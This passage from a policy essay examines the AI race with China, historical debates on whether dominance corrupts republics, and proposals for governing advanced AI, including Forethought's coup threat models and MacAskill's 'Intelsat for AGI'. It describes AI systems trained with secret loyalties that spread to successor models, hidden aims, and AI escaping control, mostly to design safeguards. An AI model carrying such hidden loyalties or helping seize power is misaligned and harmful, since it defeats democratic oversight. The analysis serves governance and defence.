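People who favour a race often reply that China would race whatever democracies did. The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In the model, two powers each choose whether to race or pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both may race, or both may pause. They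 may also both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard speeds up to overtake it.

The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei is preparing for a sprint by the laggard, and criticises him for relying on chip controls. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, so sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more good than cutting off its chips. A shortage of chips could still make the sprint fail, which is what Amodei is counting on. The model also implies that statements like Trump's make agreement harder, because both sides hear that the winner takes everything.

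How long democracies could safely slow down depends on how far ahead they are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the research group Epoch found Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months before releasing them. The lead therefore seems to be only about nine months, and NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the export controls.

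The lead in hardware is much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It thinks that besides using distillation, they can buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets.

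If that is right, racing partly defeats its own purpose, because each American advance also helps America's closest rival by giving Chinese companies something new to copy. China may also be closest in the skill that matters most. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have copied most in agentic coding, in which an AI writes and tests software largely by itself, and AI needs the same skill to help build its successor. This skill is hard to protect from copying because companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes on a customer's computer.

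Slowing down might also shrink the lead less than people expect. Suppose the lead grows by the same number of months each time the ratio of American to Chinese computing power doubles. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead that American companies have before distillation. If they gave up half their computing power, that lead would fall to about 10 months. If distillation still erased half of it, the final lead would fall from about six and a half months to about five. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back new releases might not shrink it at all, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. There is little evidence for the estimate of how much distillation erases, though ChinaTalk reports that others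 have reached broadly similar figures, with a fairly wide spread.

Chip controls could make the lead more durable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says democracies now mainly have to avoid helping China catch up. Yet Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so even a very large lead in hardware may give only a modest lead in AI.

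A longer lead could give the leader more time to manage the risks of AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a longer report from IFP, proposes that the United States extend its lead for this reason and to gain more leverage in negotiations. But a lead only gives more time if the leader uses it to slow down, and American companies are racing one another as well as China. A company that stopped for six months could lose its customers to an American rival before any Chinese company overtook it.

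That is why Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, which would require an exemption from competition law. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed calls to slow down in September because he didn't want to lose the lead over China. Unless the government changes its mind, a longer lead will do little to make AI safer.

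## Do republics stay democratic after they dominate their rivals?

The case for democracies winning the AI race assumes that they will still be democracies afterwards. An old argument predicts otherwise, on the grounds that fear of an enemy keeps a republic together. The Roman historian Sallust, writing in the 40s BC, argued that fear of Carthage kept the Senate and the people on good terms until Rome destroyed its great rival in 146 BC. He wrote that the nobles then abused their rank, the people abused their freedom, and the struggle between them tore the state apart. In his later *Histories*, he admitted that the strong had wronged the weak from the Republic's earliest days, so the harmony he missed had been a short interval.

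Niccolò Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* (published in 1531) that people who don't need to fight will fight from ambition, and that a republic without wars would grow soft or divided. But he thought quarrels between the nobles and the common people had given Rome its best laws. He partly blamed the Republic's fall on its habit of extending generals' commands in distant wars, which made soldiers loyal to their generals instead of the Senate.

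Montesquieu took up both ideas in the eighteenth century. He thought that a republic needs something to fear, and that long security corrupts it. He also argued that Rome's legions stopped thinking like citizens after years beyond the Alps and the sea. He believed that, as a general rule, foreign powers destroy small republics and large ones decay from within. He suggested a federation of small republics as a remedy.

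The old thesis claims both that citizens turn on each other when they have no enemy and that conquest puts armies in the hands of a few commanders. The distinction matters for AI because a coalition could keep its citizens united and still lose control of its weapons.

### What brought down the Roman Republic?

The dates partly support Sallust. In 133 BC, thirteen years after the fall of Carthage, a group of senators and their followers killed Tiberius Gracchus, an official who was redistributing public land. But the Republic lasted another century, and Romans did some of the worst damage to its rules when they were afraid. After two migrating peoples, the Cimbri and the Teutones, destroyed Roman armies in the north, voters elected the general Marius consul five years in a row, against the rules on re-election.

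Modern historians mostly explain the Roman Republic's fall by the army, land and money. Peter Brunt (1988), in *The Fall of the Roman Republic*, stressed that poor soldiers wanted land when they left the army. The Senate wouldn't provide it, so they relied on their generals, who could then lead them against the state. Wealth from the provinces also made winning elections more valuable. Rome's Italian allies went to war in 91 BC, largely because Rome refused them citizenship. Erich Gruen (1974), in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic*, doubted that there was a long decline. He argued that the institutions still worked until Caesar's civil war in 49 BC, and that politicians could have avoided that war.

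These explanations leave little to attribute to the loss of fear, though several of them trace back to Rome's empire. Rome is also a poor model of a modern democracy, because its most important assembly gave far more weight to the votes of the rich.

### Does constant threat do more harm?

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that a standing army and an overgrown executive would endanger liberty before long. In 1795 he argued that war brings armies, debts and taxes, and gives the executive more jobs and money to hand out. On this view, a republic is safest when it has no enemies to prepare for.

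The political scientist Harold Lasswell extended the argument to modern technology in *The Garrison State* (1941). He expected that specialists in violence, also skilled in management and propaganda, would come to rule countries under permanent threat. These rulers would keep the word "democracy" but replace real elections with votes that only approved their decisions.

The United States then spent more than 40 years in a contest with the Soviet Union and did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg credits Americans' suspicion of central power, which limited taxes, conscription and government control of industry (*In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, 2000). This is somewhat reassuring, but it means the outcome depended on resistance from people whose money and labour the state needed.

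Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) shows how Sallust and Madison could both be right. Deudney argues that free people face two dangers, anarchy between states and hierarchy within them, and that escaping one can lead into the other. A republic that arms against its neighbours may create a despot at home, and one that conquers them has to run an empire. He prefers a union whose members bind one another, as the American states did before the Civil War. The next section covers how well allies could restrain a leader in AI.

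### Athens, Britain and the United States

Athens became more democratic for its male citizens after it helped drive back the Persians in 479 BC and turned its alliance into an empire. Reformers stripped an aristocratic council of most of its powers, and the city began to pay jurors so that poorer men could serve. But in 451 BC Athens also limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents, and its subject cities had no say in its decisions. Military defeats later endangered the democracy. Oligarchs overthrew it in 411 BC, after a disastrous defeat in Sicily, and again in 404 BC with the help of victorious Sparta.

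Britain had no equal at sea after it defeated Napoleon in 1815. Within a few years, its government suspended protection against imprisonment without trial, and cavalry charged a peaceful crowd demanding reform in Manchester. Parliament then widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, after which about six men in ten could vote. Over the same period, Britain extended its rule over hundreds of millions of people who could not vote for Parliament. Fear played a part in the reforms at home, but mostly fear of unrest. The largest extension of the vote, to nearly all men and many women in 1918, came out of the First World War, which had required the efforts of the whole population.

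The American record after 1945 is mixed. The government investigated its employees' loyalty, prosecuted Communist leaders, and had the FBI spy on civil rights activists and try to discredit them. But in 1965 Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which finally gave most Black Southerners a real vote. Competition with the Soviet Union added to the pressure for civil rights because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

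After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, US military spending fell from about 5% of national income to about 3% by 2000, as Madison would have hoped. Hostility between the parties grew, as Sallust would have predicted, but Democrats and Republicans in Congress had been moving apart since the 1970s. The biggest expansion of surveillance came after the attacks of September 2001, when the country was frightened again but had no rival of comparable power.

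Dominance therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on democracy at home. All these states changed in many other ways at the same time, and there are too few of them to separate the effect of dominance from other causes.

### What larger studies measure

Statistical studies cover many more countries, but they measure how a dominant state affects other countries. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) follows countries from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth and compares each with its own past, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as geography. Rising income made democracy more likely, though less so in countries that were already rich. The effect also depended on the international order, because great powers strengthen friendly factions in weaker states. During the Cold War, for example, the United States often preferred reliable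 dictators to unpredictable democracies.

Seva Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) finds a statistical link between sudden shifts of power among the leading states of the twentieth century and waves of democracy, fascism and communism. The link held after he controlled for conditions inside each country and the spread of regimes between neighbours. He gives three reasons for it. Winners can impose their system by force, rising powers can draw other countries in through trade and aid, and governments copy whatever seems to have succeeded.

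These results suggest that a victory for democracies in AI would help democracy elsewhere, at least for a while. Most of the democracies created after the First World War had fallen by 1940. The same three forces would work for an authoritarian winner, or for a winner that stopped being a democracy after its victory. Neither study tests whether dominance changes the dominant state, and too few democracies have been dominant for us to learn much about this from statistics.

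### Soldiers who could refuse

In all these cases, rulers needed other people's cooperation. Athens' oligarchs lost power in 411 BC partly because the sailors of the fleet at Samos refused to recognise them and elected their own generals. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not done so. Lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

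Officers who refuse to take part can't always stop a general from seizing power. When the Roman general Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, but the ordinary soldiers followed him and he took the city.

If a coup needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. Real officers watch one another and join the side that looks likely to win, so the true figure would be higher. But if one AI system controlled all ten units, a single decision would determine whether they all obeyed, and the chance that they did would be 80%, or whatever the system's training had made it.

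Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could let a leader replace the people even dictators have always depended on. It describes three ways a small group or one person could seize power, even in an established democracy.

A leader could openly make the AI workforce loyal to himself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to hurriedly replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out illegal orders. Fear of a rival leads the republic to give up a protection against its own leader, which is closer to Madison's warning than to Sallust's.

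AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive might replace staff with obedient AI, then order it to build this loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually into military systems that had passed every security test.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought imagines one person with millions of superintelligent systems to plan strategy, design weapons and hack into the army's robots. The group might not need to control much military force, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

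All three depend on AI far more capable than today's, and two also require governments or armies to have deployed it widely. Smaller effects may come sooner. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that rival and eventually open models will probably match Anthropic's Mythos model at hacking, and that a much smaller group could then disrupt a country's politics. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

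Dominance makes a seizure of power more dangerous. Forethought points out that if rapid progress in AI gave one country control over all others, whoever seized power there could rule the world, perhaps indefinitely. By contrast, rivals, rebellious legions and old age all threatened a Roman emperor's rule.

### Forethought's safeguards

Automation would replace people who can refuse orders, and the proposals aim to restore that check. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, breach a project's security or give AI systems secret loyalties. No single person would command enough military AI to seize power. Governments would buy military AI from several independent companies, so that one compromised supplier couldn't subvert the whole army.

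To enforce these rules, outside auditors with access to training data and code would search models for hidden aims. Several people would review each code change. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places and check it regularly to detect tampering. Employees, auditors, both main branches of government and all major parties would know what the most capable systems could do, and many of them would have access to the same strategic advice as the leaders.

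Forethought thinks that these measures could reduce the risk to a very low level if work on them starts now, but it lists several difficulties. Laws are often ambiguous, and some steps towards a coup are legal. Strict rules slow down work, which gives a leader an excuse to remove them. Wide access to dangerous abilities helps terrorists and foreign spies, so Forethought wants military abilities to stay within government, with several bodies overseeing them.

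AI that reliably followed the law might be a better safeguard than soldiers, because nobody could bribe it with land, the way Roman generals bribed their men. But thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on all. And a leader who controlled the legislature and the courts could change the law first. Much therefore depends on how healthy a democracy is before it automates its army and civil service.

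A single national project would make most of the safeguards harder to apply. Without a comparable competitor, nobody outside the project could tell whether its models had secret loyalties, and the army would have only one supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### How healthy are the leading AI states?

Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave the United States 84, Taiwan 94 and China 9 for 2024. For the same year, the Economist Intelligence Unit gave the United States 7.85 out of 10 and China 2.11, and classed the United States as a flawed democracy.

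These scores describe the year before Donald Trump returned to office. Bright Line Watch regularly surveys American political scientists, and their average rating of US democracy fell sharply, from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. Political scientists as a group lean to the left, which may have affected their judgement of a Republican president.

Researchers also disagree about expert ratings in general. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. It found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that experts may have become gloomier. Researchers from V-Dem, which collects thousands of expert ratings, replied that such facts miss the subtler methods modern leaders use, such as pressure on judges and the press.

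The United States now passes at least one of the factual tests, because elections there can still remove people from power. In November 2026 the president's party lost both houses of Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Elections are the check that matters most before any of Forethought's scenarios begins. But a president who had lost Congress would also have more reason to look for ways around it.

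### Can anyone refuse the US government?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether an AI company can set limits on its government's use of AI. Anthropic held a $200 million contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use". In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

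In August a federal judge in California set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", because the law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a similar decision under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said that the law depends on a supplier's actions rather than its motives.

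Anthropic could still refuse, as a soldier can, but the Pentagon could replace it with a more willing supplier. Forethought recommends contract terms that limit how governments use AI, and this ruling makes such terms costly for any company that insists on them when its competitors don't. Forethought also recommends buying from several suppliers, but that can weaken this check, because the government can drop the one that objects. One can fairly object that unelected executives shouldn't decide what an elected government may do with its weapons, but in that case Congress has to set the limits.

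In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome such steps but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. Neither human authority nor civilian protection would be enough to prevent a coup. One leader could satisfy a rule about human authority by approving every strike, whereas Forethought's rule would require several people to agree.

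### The White House accord

The main federal arrangement for the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026).

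Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee will receive their reports. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no common method of testing.

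The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by that date.

This could make accidents less likely, and an auditor with good access might notice a secret loyalty. But the four layers deal with models that misbehave and don't limit what a chief executive or a president may order an obedient model to do. The chief executive's own company chooses the auditor, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks its promises.

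Relying on boards is also a weakness. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. A board that changes its mind under pressure from the president is unlikely to stand up to him over the use of AI.

### What Congress and the courts could add

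A binding law would be stronger. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before companies release new models, so Congress would have to create any licensing requirement. Members have introduced several bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

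This would help against AI that had escaped control, but much less against a coup. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, while Forethought worries most about capable models that a few insiders keep for themselves. The bill would also give the shutdown power to a department that answers to the president, so a president who planned a coup could use that power against companies whose AI had refused to help him.

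A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, which is when Forethought expects secret loyalties to spread. One of the bill's two sponsors had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

Even with both houses, Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds some support for AI safety laws in both parties but calls their scope and timing uncertain. But Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's use of AI for surveillance. Such investigations would serve Forethought's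 aim of keeping several parties informed, as long as officials comply.

Prosecutors are another possible check, and their work on AI is becoming more centralised. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force, led by the attorney general's deputies, that can ask local offices to notify it before they open or settle a case involving AI. Such coordination is normal when a subject is new, but it also gives political appointees early warning of any investigation into a company close to the president.

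If the government built AGI itself, most of these checks would be weaker, because there would be no independent companies that could be audited or could refuse to cooperate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Under its proposals, staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them, and the project would prepare for insiders trying to seize power. A president couldn't lawfully abolish a board that Congress had created by statute, though he might ignore it. Congress would need to set up the board before the project had AI that could replace the people who might refuse to go along with him.

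## How would a coalition of democracies share control of advanced AI?

Congress could create a board to restrain a national AGI project, but a president might ignore it. Foreign governments would be harder to ignore if they owned part of the project, supplied its chips and could shut down its computers. The entente strategy calls for a coalition of democracies but doesn't specify how its members would divide decisions. The most detailed proposal for dividing them is modelled on an organisation that ran communications satellites.

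### The original Intelsat

President Kennedy announced plans for a worldwide satellite communications system, which became Intelsat, in May 1961, when the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race but behind in this technology. The United States had the money and skill to build the system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It brought in other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory in the developing world, and imposing a system would have spoiled that. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their land. Without Intelsat, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own network, mainly for rich countries.

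In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for the service, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, partly because its long-distance calls to places like Hawaii and Guam counted. The agreements guaranteed that its share of the votes would never fall below 50.5%.

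Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required dropped to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

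European governments considered building a rival to the Intelsat satellite system but lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat had reached every continent by 1969, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, handed over management by 1979. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed much of Washington's reason for supporting it.

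### A version for AGI

MacAskill (2026) adapts this model in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* and calls the result "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry.

Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount if it supplied chip factories. China could invest too, though MacAskill assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder.

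| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that don't join |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

To be in good standing, a country must not attack members or train very large AI models without permission. The draft treaty sets the training limit at 10^27 calculations, and the project could change it. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% and Luxembourg about 0.03%. India could buy more, but otherwise it would hold about half of the average junior founder's 1.9%.

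The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

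### Who could decide what?

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States would have at least 52% of the votes, so it could pass or block any of these decisions on its own.

In the main version of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of them by itself. Four smaller founders could also block them by acting together, even if their combined equity were only a few percent.

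The founders together have 67% of the equity, just over the 66.7% needed for a major decision. Without support from other countries, a proposal would therefore need the votes of practically all nine founders. If only the United States and five other founders of average size supported it, they would hold about 61% and need about five more points from other countries. China couldn't block a major decision alone even if it bought the whole 23%.

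These figures are percentages of all the equity, but companies can't vote and the project would sell the 23% in stages. The United States would have a larger share of the equity that carries votes. Before any sales, it would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, if the equity of countries in good standing carried votes, and 52 of 67, or about 78%, if it didn't.

The draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the rule that six founders must agree. Under that text, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought enough equity, which would be more than 11 percentage points if only the founders' and buyers' equity carried votes. The six-founder rule is therefore the main protection for the smaller members, and a final treaty would have to include it.

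Weighted voting is common where members contribute very different amounts. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, where amendments need 85% of the votes and only the United States has enough to block them alone. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes, which suggests that rich countries will accept small shares, at least in a bank. The overview also reports that weighted voting makes it easier to bring in powerful countries, but exposes weaker ones to exploitation and lowers compliance. These patterns need checking, because its author spent only about 20 hours on it and got much of the information from language models.

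### Is a coalition less likely to turn authoritarian?

MacAskill argues that each member of a coalition would fear that the others might disempower it, so all of them would insist on checks and balances. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill also argues that several countries writing the AI's constitution together would be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state.

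The earlier illustration, in which four leaders would all have to conspire, gave each leader an equal say, but MacAskill's voting rules do not. Suppose each of the nine founding countries has an independent 20% chance of turning authoritarian. If they had equal votes, the chance of an authoritarian majority would be only about 2%. But the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can decide ordinary matters on its own. The risk that an authoritarian government controls those decisions is therefore 20%, the same as in a project run by the United States alone.

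The risks probably wouldn't be independent either. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an authoritarian wave, and each founder has a 60% chance of turning authoritarian during a wave and a 10% chance otherwise. The risk for any one country is still 20%, but the risk that several turn authoritarian together is much higher than if the risks were independent.

| Founders that turn authoritarian | Independent risks | With possible waves |
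|---|---|---|
| The United States, which could then carry ordinary decisions | 20% | 20% |
| Any five or more of the nine | 2% | 15% |
| The United States and at least five others, the fewest that could carry a major decision | 0.2% | 7% |
| The United States or any four founders, who could block a major decision | 25% | 27% |

Even with waves, the coalition cuts the risk for major decisions from 20% to 7%. These numbers are invented, but with other numbers the plan would still protect the decisions on its list and do very little for the others.

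The list of major decisions is therefore crucial. Choosing when to deploy a model is a major decision, but using it inside the project beforehand might not be. An American government with a majority of ordinary votes might then be able to use an unreleased model to plan a coup, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, without asking anyone. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count large-scale internal use as deployment and let every founder's inspectors see what the project's AI was doing.

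The list also includes enforcing the treaty. Including it protects small members from punishment by the United States, but it also lets the United States block any penalty against itself. If the United States broke the rules, the other founders couldn't outvote it and would have to rely on physical controls.

### Could the host country seize the project?

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Once the project had built AGI, American troops or officials could take over the American data centres, and no vote would stop them. MacAskill proposes two defences against this.

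The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of the key, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. In its simplest form, two people must cooperate. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so one person alone learns nothing about the key, but two people can combine their points to find the line. To require six people, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and each founder gets one point. Five founders who conspired would learn nothing about the key.

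This protects the weights in storage, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. A government that controlled the building could try to copy the weights from the machines while they were working, or keep the machines running. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible.

His other defence is to give the leaders of all the founding countries kill switches. These would work only if the other founders noticed a seizure in time and dared to act. Leaders could also use them by mistake or under pressure. If each of the nine had a 2% chance per year of doing so, and any one switch were enough, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk, but would make it easier for the United States to stop them before they could act.

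MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse kill switches. As a milder alternative, he repeats Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the other eight could destroy about 22% of the chips, leaving the United States with 78%. If they owned half, a seizure would leave the United States with far fewer chips. In either case, it could still run the AGI on its remaining chips if it had copied the weights.

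A coalition could also build shared control into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. A host that seized such chips couldn't use them for new training without the others' approval. But engineers still have to build these features without making chips slower or less secure, and a country with AGI might find a way around them.

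When Intelsat was set up in the 1960s with a promise to renegotiate, the United States expected its lead to shrink, so it gave up little by agreeing to weaker terms later. MacAskill's draft treaty is also meant to be interim, but AGI might make the American lead grow. The United States would then have less reason to share power when the treaty was due to be replaced than when it signed.

### A partnership without votes

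Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies, in which Washington would make the decisions. He mentions Britain, the Netherlands, other European countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible members. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of theft, but it could later share information with China and perhaps allow inspections.

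Belfield models the AI partnership on the F-35 fighter jet program. Allies helped pay for the jet, and their contributions determined how much technology they received, which contracts their firms could bid for and how early they got the aircraft. In the AI partnership, allies would be notified and consulted but would probably have no formal say, because Belfield thinks voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could still object or leave, so the United States would have to act in a way that most of them could accept.

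The allies' power to leave matters most while the project still needs their money and chips. Once the project had built AGI, they might have nothing left to withdraw. Belfield would also put the main computing clusters in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so the allies couldn't stop a seizure. His partnership would restrain the United States mainly before AGI, whereas MacAskill tries to keep some restraints afterwards.

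Shared control would make secret plans harder. Several governments and companies would know when a large training run was due, how much computing power it would use and what the safety tests found. A president who wanted to launch a surprise attack with the new AI would have to hide the plan from all of them or persuade them. Belfield thinks this would reassure rivals, who might otherwise try to sabotage the project.

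He would build the partnership in stages. The members would buy the next generation of chips together and train one model, then decide whether to pay for a larger one. If this worked, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Private developers would gradually have to join it or build smaller models, even if no government banned private training runs.

### Would the alternatives be better?

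Belfield ranks the partnership against projects run by private companies and by one government, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One government | The US and its allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding an adversarial race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peacefulness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
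| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are his judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate. They also don't show how far apart the options are. If the allied partnership has only a tiny chance of happening, ranking first on five other criteria doesn't help it much.

MacAskill reaches similar conclusions about a project run by the United States alone. Partners would make it more legitimate, more likely to share its benefits and less likely to produce a dictatorship. Pooling their efforts might also give them a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But more governments would mean more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. Slow or incompetent decisions could let a rival get ahead, or let the AI escape control.

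Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. But several Americans also spied on the project, so excluding allies wouldn't have kept it secure. To resist a determined foreign intelligence service, a project would need intrusive vetting, limits on travel and windowless secure rooms. These measures would slow research and drive some researchers away, whether or not allies took part. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and rising costs, but that doesn't show how much its foreign partners contributed to them.

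MacAskill tries to limit bureaucracy by giving the allies a say in only a few decisions. Forethought summarises the idea as letting the United States run things day to day. The drawback is that, because of how the votes are divided, the allies can't stop decisions outside those few.

MacAskill's strongest doubts about a joint project come from comparing it with regulated private companies. A joint project would end the race between companies and probably protect its models better, but it would concentrate power and might reduce innovation. He has become more doubtful since first writing the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will solve alignment because their customers demand it. If both happen, there is less need for a single cautious project. But private development could also concentrate power. One company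 could pull far ahead, and the heads of a few American companies may have more in common with one another than the leaders of nine countries do.

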